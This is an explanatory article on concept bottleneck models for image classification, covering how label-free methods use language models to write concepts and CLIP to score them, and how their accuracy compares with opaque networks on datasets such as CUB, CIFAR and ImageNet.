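# Label-free concept discovery with foundation models and its accuracy gap with opaque networks

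## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what does "label-free" remove?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that decides in two steps. It first scores an input, usually an image, on a list of properties that a person can recognise and usually name, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing". Then it predicts the class from those scores. The properties are called concepts, and the list is the concept set. The layer of scores is a bottleneck because no other information about the input reaches the final decision. An ordinary neural network also computes intermediate features, but they have no stated meaning, so researchers call such a network opaque, or a black box. The survey *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026) describes a CBM's intermediate concepts as only "ideally human-understandable".

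Early concept bottleneck models (CBMs) needed people to record which concepts each training image showed. Label-free CBMs use foundation models for this instead, which are large networks trained once on broad data and reused for many tasks. Researchers still disagree about how much accuracy a classifier loses by basing its decisions on named concepts, and how much more it loses when a machine supplies them.

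### One bird, one correction

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the design its present name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and wrote it as f(g(x)). The function g turns the input x into k concept scores, and f turns those scores into a class. Usually f is linear, so it computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class and picks the class with the highest sum.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a small CBM of this sort that uses six concepts to tell apart two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. The table shows how a model with only three of those concepts would classify one photograph of a Savannah sparrow, using weights and scores invented for illustration. Positive contributions favour the Savannah sparrow, and negative ones favour Le Conte's.

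| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution | Score after correction | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped chest | +3 | 0.1 | +0.3 | 1.0 | +3.0 |
| white throat | +1 | 0.9 | +0.9 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| warm-coloured eyebrow | −2 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Total | | | −0.4 | | +2.3 |

Under the usual logistic formula, a total of −0.4 gives a 40% probability of Savannah, so the model predicts "Le Conte's". A reader can find the error in the column of scores, because the chest in the photograph is plainly striped but the model scored that concept 0.1. The user sets the score to 1, f runs again, and the probability of Savannah rises to 91%. This correction is called an intervention, and it needs no retraining. It changes only a number inside the model, and Koh and colleagues stress that a concept can be useful for prediction without causing the class.

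Researchers hope that people who can read and correct a model's decisions this way will make better ones. Koh and colleagues tested the effect of corrections by simulating them on a model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3. Replacing two of the model's ten concept scores with the radiologists' values cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Real users have gained less. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave CBMs to 12 people with dermatology expertise and to 104 lay people playing Blackjack. Participants' decisions moved closer to the model's, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Bogani and colleagues ran larger studies, with a total of 705 people. In the sparrow task, accuracy was 73% for people working alone, 79% when they saw the model's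 answer, 82% when they also saw its concepts, and 83% when they could also edit those concepts. The last two figures are significantly higher than for working alone, but not than for seeing only the answer. Editing beat seeing only the answer, at 86%, only after the researchers excluded the third of participants who never touched a concept, and those who chose to edit may have been more motivated. In a parallel task with fraudulent emails, where the concepts were vaguer ("time pressure", "operational tone"), showing or editing concepts gave no overall advantage over showing only the answer.

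The evidence for debugging is stronger. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) trained models on deliberately skewed data, such as a set in which every photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat. They then asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to look at the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and delete those that made no sense. This took about 34 seconds per model. Accuracy on the affected class, in new images without the skew, rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it slightly. Retraining on images from the new setting, if they were available, would have given 82.4%.

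### The original recipe and its price

Koh and colleagues built a CBM out of an ordinary image network. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and added a training penalty whenever a unit disagreed with the human label for its concept. They compared three training schedules:

- Independent training fits g to the human concept labels, and separately fits f to predict the class from those same human labels.
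- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g actually produces, mistakes included.
- Joint training fits both at once. A setting, λ, fixes how much the concept labels count against the class labels.

In these first results, the independent model misclassified 24.0% of the bird photographs in the test set, the sequential model 24.3% and the joint model 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network without concepts. On the x-rays, all three bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard network.

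The joint model scored better on birds, but joint training lets the class labels change the concept scores, which can then drift from what their names mean (the root of the problem called leakage). In one x-ray model with a very small λ, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the predictions slightly worse. The independent models, trained on true concept values from the start, improved most when concept values were corrected.

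The birds come from CUB, now the standard test for CBMs. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr, took 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online bird identification tool, and sorted them into 28 groups; belly colour alone has 15 options. Crowdworkers then filled in the attributes for each image, about 3.7 million entries in total for a dataset that is small by current standards.

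Koh and colleagues cleaned those entries by majority vote, because each came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and workers could disagree on whether a belly was "red" or "rufous". They gave every photograph of a species the answers that won the vote within that species, and kept only the attributes that held for at least 10 species, which left 112 concepts. This reduced the millions of original judgements to one set of 112 labels for each of 200 species, so a bird photographed from behind can still be labelled as having a striped breast. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) documents that the noise remains a problem. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, also warns that some CUB images appear in ImageNet, a large photo collection on which many networks train, so such a network may already have been trained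 on part of the CUB test set.

Cost is one obstacle to labeling concepts, since crowdworkers can judge a beak but the x-ray concepts needed radiologists. *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, an undated draft teaching chapter by the PyC Team, which develops a concept-model software library, lists the original method's assumptions. Someone must know in advance every concept that matters for the task, be able to collect labels for all of them on all the training data, and be allowed to store those labels. Privacy rules may forbid storing them for medical or demographic attributes.

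### Tools for doing without the labels

Most later methods start from a backbone, which is a pretrained network with its last layer removed. The backbone turns an image into a vector of numbers called features, typically several hundred or more. Researchers usually freeze the backbone's weights and train only the layers added on top.

The simplest model to put on top of a backbone is a linear classifier. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced such classifiers, called linear probes, as a way to examine what the layers of a network make available. A linear probe fitted to the class labels is the obvious opaque model to compare with a CBM on the same backbone, since both use the same features and normally end in a linear rule, but only the CBM has to go through concepts. Fine-tuning, which retrains the backbone itself for the task, gives a more accurate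 opaque model than the probe on most image datasets.

CLIP is both a popular backbone and the tool that made concept labels dispensable. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both output vectors in the same space. Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. Of the N × N ways to match an image with a text, N are genuine, and training pushes the vectors of genuine pairs together and those of the other N² − N apart. Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

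cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. To score a photograph for "striped chest", one encodes the photograph and the phrase as vectors and takes their cosine, so nobody has to label any chests.

The same method can classify images from class names alone, but it misses some of the class information in CLIP's features. On ImageNet, a linear classifier trained on those features with labelled images reached 85.4% accuracy, 9.2 points higher than classification from class names.

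CLIP can score how well a phrase matches an image, and a large language model can write the phrases, so a person doesn't have to. Given the name of a bird, for example, the language model lists features to look for.

The last tool is a sparse final layer, which keeps the result readable. With 112 concepts and 200 species, a full linear layer has 22,400 weights, and users won't read through 112 contributions to check one prediction. Adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights during training drives most of them to exactly zero, so each class depends on only a few concepts. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) applied this to ordinary deep features and tested whether it helped human participants detect spurious correlations and understand misclassifications. It made the networks easier to debug, but the remaining features still had no names.

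### Post-hoc CBM, the step between

Yuksekgonul and colleagues combined most of these pieces in their post-hoc CBM. They leave an existing network unchanged and look for concepts as directions in its feature space.

One way to find a concept's direction is to use example images. For "stripes", this meant taking 50 pairs of images, one with stripes and one without in each pair, and fitting a linear boundary between the two groups. The vector perpendicular to that boundary is a concept activation vector, an idea from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). An image's concept score measures how far its feature vector extends along the concept vector c. It is computed as (f(x) · c) / ‖c‖², where f(x) now stands for the backbone's features. A sparse linear layer turns the scores into a class. The example images need not come from the task's own training data, so concepts learned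 from one dataset can be used for another.

The other way uses text instead of example images. If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, the vector that CLIP's text encoder produces for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector. To choose the concepts, Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up each class in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers."

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday classes, a linear probe on CLIP features scored 70.1%. The post-hoc CBM scored 52.0% with concepts from example images and 60.0% with concepts from text. The improvement may not come from the text itself, because the text version used 527 concepts and the image version used 170. On a skin-lesion task, the method came close to the original network with eight concepts, though these came from a dataset annotated for dermatology. It scored 0.947 against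 the network's 0.963 on AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones.

A hybrid version exists for cases like CIFAR-100. Once the concept part is fixed, a second linear classifier works directly on the backbone's features, and its output is added to the concept total to make up for what the concepts missed. This residual raised the text version's accuracy to 69.1%, almost matching the probe. It is also a side channel, because it lets unnamed features influence the decision without passing through the concepts. Koh and colleagues considered a side channel in 2020 and warned that it would prevent clean interventions on a single concept.

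### What "label-free" takes away

The name "label-free" comes from *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023). They pointed out that post-hoc CBMs still needed either annotated example images or CLIP as the backbone. They proposed a procedure that works on any backbone, in which a language model writes the concepts and CLIP scores them.

In the original approach, people choose the concepts, label images with them, and check that the resulting scores measure the intended concepts. Label-free methods differ in how much of this work they automate.

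| Method | Choosing the concepts | Labelling the images | Checking the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM (Koh and colleagues) | People, from bird guides or clinical practice | Crowdworkers or radiologists | Against held-out human labels |
| Post-hoc CBM, example images (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | People, or an existing concept library | People, 50 image pairs per concept | People read the largest weights |
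| Post-hoc CBM, text (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | ConceptNet | CLIP | People read the largest weights |
| Label-free CBM (Oikarinen and colleagues) | GPT-3, then automatic filters | CLIP | Against CLIP's own scores |

"Label-free" strictly refers to the labelling, and even there the word is loose. As PyC Team note, the class labels stay, so somebody still has to say which photograph shows a Savannah sparrow. Concept labels usually exist too, but a machine produces them. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls them surrogate labels and describes several sources, among them similarity scores like CLIP's, detectors that draw a box around the concept, and yes-or-no questions put to a vision-language model (one trained on images and text together). Machine labels are cheaper than human ones, but they still require computation. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models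 from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) automatically annotates only roughly 1,000 images per concept because annotating the full dataset would take too much.

Choosing the concepts is a separate step from labelling them, but most label-free methods automate it too. According to *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), these methods usually use a vocabulary supplied by experts if there is one, and otherwise have a language model write it. Other methods don't use a written list. For example, *AnyBottle* (2026), which prefers the term "annotation-free", starts from a pool of candidate concepts extracted from a frozen backbone without supervision. Some human labelling can also be restored. Debole and colleagues had experts label as little as 1% of the data and used the geometry of a vision-language model's features to spread those labels to the rest. The resulting concept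 scores were more accurate than those of models relying on the vision-language model alone.

Removing human concept labels also tends to remove a check on the model's concept predictions, even if no one intends it. Koh and colleagues had human labels to compare with, so they could report that their models got about 3% of bird concepts wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues instead drop any concept whose scores agree too little with CLIP's on held-out images. That catches a concept the backbone failed to pick up, but not one that CLIP itself gets wrong. They also ran a user study of interpretability, but to evaluate the method, not to check every new model. Tests of intervention can be circular in the same way. In the label-free experiments of *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), CLIP generates the concept labels, and a simulated user corrects the model with "true values" that are test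 labels generated by the same process.

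## How can a list of words written by a language model become a classifier?

The label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues puts two layers on top of a frozen backbone. If f(x) is the backbone's feature vector for an image x, the model computes

concept scores = W_c f(x)

class totals = W_F × (concept scores) + b_F

and picks the class with the highest total. W_c has one row per concept, W_F has one row per class, and b_F is a constant for each class. Both layers are linear, so together they amount to a single linear layer on the features, and one could train them on class labels without ever involving a concept. Nothing would then connect a row of W_c to a phrase such as "a red head".

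Oikarinen and colleagues turn the list into a classifier in four steps. They prompt a language model to write the phrases, then use CLIP to score every training image against every phrase. Next they fit W_c to match those scores, and finally they fit W_F to the class labels. Later researchers still use this method. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, from November 2026, includes the official code as a baseline.

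### Writing the list and cutting it down

Oikarinen and colleagues used three prompts to ask GPT-3 about each class. One was "List the most important features for recognizing something as a", followed by the class name. With the other two, they asked for things commonly seen around the class and for its superclasses, the broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt starts with two worked examples, which stay the same for every dataset. For "scuba diver", the answers to the features prompt included "a wet suit", "flippers" and "a diving tank". Because the output is random, they ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers.

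Because of the prompt about surroundings, the list contains more than visible parts of an object. The concepts for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday classes, include "a gas station" and "a road", so what surrounds a car in a photograph can raise the score for the car class.

GPT-3 made the most difference on CUB, a dataset of bird images. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried taking concepts from ConceptNet, the database used for the post-hoc CBM, and it did almost as well on most datasets. But ConceptNet contained nothing about names like "Groove billed Ani", and the CUB model built from it classified about 2% of test images correctly.

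The raw list is messy, so five filters follow. The table shows what each removed from one list of 177 concepts for CIFAR-10.

| Filter removes | Cut-off | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long phrases | Over 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Restated class names | Similarity to a class name above 0.85 | "a cat", "cars", "vehicle" | 164 |
| Near-duplicates | Similarity to another concept above 0.9 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
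| Concepts missing from the images | Mean of the five highest CLIP scores below 0.25 | "a mechanic", "passengers", "legs" | 147 |
| Concepts the backbone cannot reproduce | Similarity to CLIP's scores below 0.45 | "a coffee mug", "a bed", "a wheel" | 142 |

The length limit keeps explanations simple, but it can also remove real traits that take many words to describe. One of the three phrases it removed described feet with two toes pointing forward and two backward, an anatomical trait of some birds.

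The class-name filter prevents explanations of the form "this is a cat because it is a cat". It compares two phrases by combining their similarity in CLIP's text encoder with their similarity in a separate sentence encoder, which captures both visual and purely verbal likeness. The duplicate filter uses the same measure, and it merged "a large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" into "a large body", presumably losing a distinction between trucks and horses.

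The other two filters exist because a model can't learn a concept properly from images that don't show it. The CLIP cut-off runs before training, the similarity cut-off runs after W_c is fitted, and both depend on CLIP's scores. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals with legs, yet filtering removed both "legs" and "long legs", probably because CLIP gives low scores on such small images.

Filtering is meant more to make the classifier easier to understand than to make it more accurate. Removing any one filter, or all of them, changed CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But in the unfiltered model, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", and "a bed" had a small positive weight. The filters also save memory on ImageNet. They cut one list from 9,087 concepts to 4,380, and training without them didn't fit on the available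 hardware.

### From phrases to scores

The next step runs CLIP over the whole training set. With N images and M concepts, the result is a table P with N rows and M columns, where

P_ij = E_I(x_i) · E_T(t_j)

E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text encoders, x_i is an image and t_j is a phrase. Each column of P ranks the training images by how well they fit one phrase. For more than a million ImageNet images and thousands of phrases, P has billions of entries, but CLIP only has to encode each image and each phrase once.

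The text version of the post-hoc CBM uses these numbers directly as concept scores, which requires CLIP to be the backbone. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use P as a target, training W_c so that each concept unit (one row of W_c and the score it produces) responds to the training images roughly as CLIP does for that unit's phrase. After training, the classifier needs CLIP only if CLIP is the backbone.

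The idea of comparing a unit with a column of P comes from *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022). *CLIP-Dissect* starts with a unit in a trained network, records the unit's response to a set of images, and searches 20,000 common English words for the one whose column of CLIP scores best matches those responses. Label-free CBM instead starts with a word and trains a unit to match that word's column.

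Everything then depends on what counts as a match. Plain cosine similarity between the two columns of numbers worked badly for Oikarinen and Weng, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. Most images show no antlers, for example, and small differences among those images say little about whether a unit detects antlers. Their best measure, SoftWPMI, is based on mutual information and avoids this, but it isn't differentiable, so gradient training can't use it. For Label-free CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues designed a replacement that they call "cos cubed":

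sim(t_i, q_i) = (q̄_i³ · P̄_i³) / (‖q̄_i³‖ ‖P̄_i³‖)

Here q_i lists the unit's outputs on all N images, and P_i is the matching column of P. The bar means subtracting the list's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and the cube applies to each entry. The result is a cosine, so it lies between −1 and 1. Training adjusts W_c to maximize the sum of these similarities over all concepts, and stops when the similarity on held-out images starts to fall.

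An invented example shows why the cube helps. Suppose the phrase is "antlers", and there are five training images and two candidate units, A and B.

| Image | CLIP score | Unit A | Unit B | CLIP, cubed | A, cubed | B, cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer with antlers | 0.30 | 5 | 4 | 7.18 | 5.40 | 1.84 |
| Deer without antlers | 0.22 | −1 | 4 | 0.00 | −0.67 | 1.84 |
| Horse | 0.20 | −1 | −1 | −0.11 | −0.67 | −0.54 |
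| Truck | 0.19 | 2 | −1 | −0.38 | 0.08 | −0.54 |
| Ship | 0.19 | 0 | −1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.54 |

Unit A responds strongly to antlers and is noisy elsewhere. Unit B responds to any deer. Standardising the columns without cubing them gives B a slightly higher similarity, 0.79 against 0.76, because its responses to images unrelated to antlers are less noisy. With cubing, A scores 0.98 and B 0.69. Cubing turns a standardised value of 2 into 8 but leaves 1 at 1 and shrinks 0.5 to about 0.1, so the few images with the highest CLIP scores determine the result.

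B would still pass the filter's cut-off of 0.45, so a unit that detects deer in general could stay in the model under the name "antlers".

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measure on the output units of an ImageNet network, where each unit stands for one known class. Each unit had to be matched to its class name out of all 1,000. Averaged over four sets of images, plain cosine gave the right name for 10% of the units, cos cubed for 63% and SoftWPMI for 77%. Choosing cos cubed because it can be used in training therefore means giving up some accuracy compared with SoftWPMI.

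### A last layer short enough to read

W_c stays fixed from here on, and the class labels come in for the first time. The final layer solves

minimise over W_F and b_F: Σ_i L_ce(W_F f_c(x_i) + b_F, y_i) + λ R(W_F)

R(W_F) = (1 − α) ½ ‖W_F‖² + α ‖W_F‖₁

where f_c(x_i) is the vector of concept scores for image i and y_i is its true class. The term L_ce is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the true class a low probability. R is the elastic-net penalty. Its first part adds up the squares of all the weights and its second part adds up their absolute sizes. With α at 0.99, the absolute sizes dominate.

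This part of the penalty makes some weights exactly zero. The solver, GLM-SAGA, comes from *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. It alternates ordinary gradient steps with a shrinking step, which moves every weight a fixed amount towards zero, stopping if it reaches zero. If the amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.40 and a weight of 0.06 becomes 0. The squared part of the penalty only divides each weight by a constant slightly above 1, so it never makes a weight exactly zero. It is useful when several features are strongly correlated, because the classifier then tends to use them together instead of using one chosen arbitrarily.

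The strength of the penalty, λ, controls how many weights are non-zero. GLM-SAGA starts with a λ so large that every weight is zero, then lowers it in 100 steps by default, using each solution as the starting point for the next. This gives a series of models, from all-zero to almost dense, and the user picks one. Oikarinen and colleagues chose λ so that each class had 25 to 35 non-zero weights. On ImageNet, 34,550 of about 4.5 million weights were non-zero.

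Solvers for this problem had existed for years, but they were slow at this scale. With 50,000 images and 2,048 features per image, the standard program, glmnet, took almost 13 hours on a six-core processor, while GLM-SAGA took 33 minutes on a graphics card. Researchers still use GLM-SAGA with the same α, for example in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*.

Some evidence suggests that sparsity helps people follow a model. In an experiment from the paper that introduced GLM-SAGA, crowdworkers saw pictures of five features that a network used for a class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. They then guessed which of three photographs the network would rate highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time when the network had a sparse final layer and 36% when it had an ordinary one. Random guessing would give 33%. The features had no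 names, so the benefit came from having fewer of them.

In the table, the number of concepts grows roughly with the number of classes, except for CUB, for which Oikarinen and colleagues used only the prompt about features. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are standard image networks of different sizes.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | CLIP image encoder |
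| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 824 | CLIP image encoder |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 211 | ResNet-18 trained on CUB |
| Places365 (scenes) | 365 | 2,202 | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,505 | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet |

A full run took between a few minutes and 20 hours on a single graphics card (an Nvidia Tesla P100). Most of that time went into running CLIP and the backbone over the training images, which is necessary only once per dataset. After that, training a new model took less than four hours, even on ImageNet. The ImageNet model reached about 72% accuracy and was, as far as its developers knew, the first CBM at that scale.

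### Reading one decision and changing it

Before explaining a decision, Oikarinen and colleagues standardise each concept score to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images. A concept's contribution is then its weight times this standardised score, as in the sparrow example.

In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly classified a photograph as a red-headed woodpecker. The largest contribution came from the concept "a red head", and the low score for "a rosy breast" also counted in the woodpecker's favour. The table illustrates the sum for those two concepts, using invented numbers and the purple finch as a rival species.

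| Concept | Score | Woodpecker weight | Contribution | Finch weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a red head | +4.0 | +0.9 | +3.6 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| a rosy breast | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | +3.9 | | +1.6 |

A negative score times a negative weight gives a positive contribution, which the published charts label "NOT a rosy breast". That label is a bit too strong, because a score of −0.5 only means that the image is half a standard deviation below the training average for that concept, and an average bird may not have a rosy breast either.

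Standardising the scores also affects how one corrects the model. In one case, the model misclassified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because the score for "a hat" was 2.70. Setting that score to 0 corrected the prediction. A score of 0 means that the image is average for that concept, not that it certainly contains no hat.

Sometimes the scores look right and the weights are at fault. One photograph of a hamper came out as "shopping basket", although the model gave a high score to "made of rope or string", which fits hampers better. Oikarinen and colleagues raised that concept's weight for "hamper" and lowered it for "shopping basket" by the same amount, Δw. Such a change closes the gap between the two totals by 2 × Δw × score, so to overcome a gap of Δa with a margin b one needs

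Δw = (Δa + b) / (2 × score)

Five edits of this kind, which changed ten weights, corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 21 out of 50,000. The edits were chosen because they helped on those same images, so the gain on new images could be smaller. Still, this kind of repair would be hard to attempt on a network with unnamed features.

This method cannot fix some other errors. If no concept separates two species of snake because they differ in a fine pattern that is hard to put into words, someone has to add a concept and retrain both layers.

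### What crowdworkers thought of the concepts

Two months after first posting the paper, Oikarinen and colleagues added a two-part user study of the ImageNet model, run on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The study isn't in the official conference version.

The first part tested whether the concept units match their names. For each of the 4,505 units, three workers saw the ten validation images that scored highest and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the unit's name described the images. For comparison, workers also rated the 2,048 units in the backbone's last hidden layer, using names from CLIP-Dissect.

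| | Mean rating | "Agree" or "strongly agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Concept units of the label-free CBM | 3.91 | 76.4% |
| Ordinary units of the backbone | 3.65 | 65.2% |

Four of the paper's authors then rated 100 units from each model without knowing which model each came from. They were stricter than the crowdworkers, with averages of 3.66 and 3.30, but ranked the models in the same order.

The difference between units trained to match a name and units named afterwards is real, but smaller than one might expect. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because workers saw only the highest-scoring images and so couldn't notice a unit that misses most examples of its concept. A unit for "antlers" that responds to every deer could also do well if its top ten deer happen to have antlers.

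In the second part, workers compared explanations of single decisions. For each of 350 images, they saw two lists naming the five concepts that contributed most to the decision, one from the label-free CBM and one from another model, and chose the more reasonable list. With three alternative models and three workers per comparison, there were 3,150 judgements. Workers preferred the label-free CBM to the ordinary ResNet-50 about 64% of the time, and to a ResNet-50 with a sparse final layer 65% of the time. These figures rose to 74% and 79% after the researchers dropped every worker who had given a contradictory answer.

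The remaining alternative was a label-free CBM with a dense final layer, and workers had no clear preference between it and the sparse version. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, in which sparsity made a large difference, because the two studies measured different things. Dense and sparse versions often have nearly the same top five concepts, so the lists look equally reasonable. Those five often account for 60–70% of the sparse model's decision but only a few per cent of the dense model's, and a worker who sees only the names can't tell.

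The study also used only images that all four models had classified correctly. It shows that people find the explanations plausible when the model is right, but it didn't test whether the explanations would help anyone notice errors.

### What people still decide

The procedure needs no concept labels, but it does rely on many human choices. Oikarinen and colleagues wrote the prompts and the worked examples, and decided to use only one of the three prompts for birds. They set the five filter cut-offs mainly by trial and error, looking for models that seemed useful and explainable. These include the 0.45 limit, which they picked by hand as a sign that a unit is interpretable. They also judged that a reader can manage 25 to 35 weights per class, and that this range doesn't lose too much accuracy.

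Most of these settings carry over to a new dataset, but the limit on CLIP scores doesn't. It was 0.25 for the two CIFAR datasets, 0.26 for the bird dataset, and 0.28 for Places365 and ImageNet, because the highest scores depend on image quality and the number of images. Oikarinen and colleagues also concede that GPT-3 may lack the knowledge to name some important concepts, and suggest pairing it with a human expert.

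The explanations also depend partly on chance. Generating the ImageNet list again with the same prompts changed accuracy by no more than a tenth of a point, but it changed the explanations. Some concepts appeared in both versions with different contributions, and others appeared in only one. This is awkward for a method meant to explain decisions, because two equally accurate models can produce different explanations for the same photograph. *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lai, 2024) proposes a variant that is a little less accurate but more stable when the images or the concept set change slightly.

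Nobody can now repeat the first step exactly through OpenAI's public service, because the lists came from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI scheduled for withdrawal on 4 January 2024. OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement, but its *Deprecations* page gives 28 September 2026 as that model's shutdown date.

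## What other methods start from words, and what do they change?

Most methods that build on the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues still start with phrases and then apply a classifier to the phrases' scores, but they replace one step. Some choose the phrases differently or take the labels from a source other than CLIP. More recent methods skip training on the task or use no concept list.

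### Choosing phrases by optimisation

The filters in label-free CBM remove bad phrases, but they don't test whether the remaining ones separate the classes. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) start from a much larger pool and select concepts by solving an optimisation problem. Their method, LaBo, collects 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, at about 20 cents a class, with prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like". A smaller language model cuts the sentences into phrases, so "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest". A string search then removes class names. Ambiguous class names can mislead GPT-3, which described birds when asked about the flower called bird of paradise, so Yang and colleagues added the word "flower" to the prompt.

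For each class y, LaBo has a pool of candidate phrases S_y and picks a subset C_y of fixed size, 50 by default, that maximises

F(C_y) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(c₁, c₂)

The D(c) sum runs over the chosen phrases and favors those that fit few classes. Each class's share of a phrase is the average CLIP similarity between the phrase and that class's training images, divided by the total of these averages over all classes. D(c) is the sum of share × log(share) over the classes. With four classes, shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give −0.59, while four equal shares give −1.39, so the more specific phrase scores higher.

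The φ sum is higher when the chosen phrases are varied. For every candidate c₁ in the pool, chosen or not, it adds the similarity between c₁ and the closest chosen phrase c₂. Suppose a pool contains "red head", "crimson crown" and "webbed feet". Each phrase has a similarity of 1 to itself, "red head" and "crimson crown" have a similarity of 0.9, and the other pairs have 0.3. Choosing the two head phrases gives 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3, while choosing "red head" and "webbed feet" gives 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9.

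In this example, "crimson crown" would add 2.2 to an empty set but only 0.1 to a set that already holds the other two phrases. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular. Trying every set of 50 phrases would take far too long, but for submodular functions a greedy search, which adds the best remaining phrase at each step, reaches at least a fixed fraction of the best possible score.

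LaBo uses CLIP's scores unchanged, so it learns only a matrix with one weight for each pair of class and phrase. A weight starts higher if GPT-3 wrote the phrase for that class. A softmax keeps all weights positive, so no phrase can count directly against a class. Without the softmax, mean accuracy over 11 datasets fell from 85.7% to 81.3%.

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear probe on the same CLIP image encoder.

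| Training images per class | LaBo, mean accuracy | Linear probe, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 51.7% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| All | 85.7% | 87.4% |

The knowledge in the phrases greatly improves accuracy when there is one image per class, but lowers it when there are 16. With all the training data, the choice of phrases has little effect on accuracy. A random selection from the same pool scored 85.1%, and on ImageNet, phrases from the smallest version of GPT-3 worked as well as those from the largest.

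The phrases also describe the images less well than the accuracy suggests. Yang and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of ten images a highly weighted phrase described. They picked 24% of the images from the phrase's own class and 14% of the images that CLIP ranked highest for the phrase. The low resolution of the CIFAR images partly explains these low rates. Selecting phrases at random instead of with the submodular function raised the 14% to 22.5%, perhaps because the function favours specific phrases that are harder for CLIP to match. Some phrases aren't visual, such as "named after the city of barberton", which has one of the three largest weights for the Barberton daisy.

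### A list short enough to read

Fifty phrases for each of 200 bird species makes 10,000 concepts, more than anyone is likely to check. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted a short list that serves all classes. They had also noticed that random words, in large numbers, classify images about as well as GPT-3's phrases.

Their method, usually called LM4CV, doesn't search through phrases directly. It first learns K vectors in CLIP's feature space, together with a classifier on top of them, from the class labels. These vectors could end up far from anything that text can express, so training adds a penalty for each vector E_j:

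distance = √((E_j − μ) S⁻¹ (E_j − μ)ᵀ)

Here μ is the mean of the text vectors of all candidate phrases and S is their covariance matrix. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the phrases vary little. After training, the method replaces each learned vector with the closest unused phrase. A new linear layer then learns to predict the class from CLIP's scores for the K phrases.

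On CUB, 8 phrases gave 31.7% accuracy, 16 gave 48.6% and 32 gave 60.3%. Going from 32 phrases to 200 added less than four points. LaBo, restricted to one phrase per species (200 in total), scored 60.9%. The search matters with 32 phrases, since 32 drawn at random from the same pool scored 40.6%, and leaving out the penalty lowered the result to 55.9%. But the pool doesn't have to describe the task's own classes, since phrases that GPT-3 wrote for ImageNet classes did just as well on CUB, at 60.4%.

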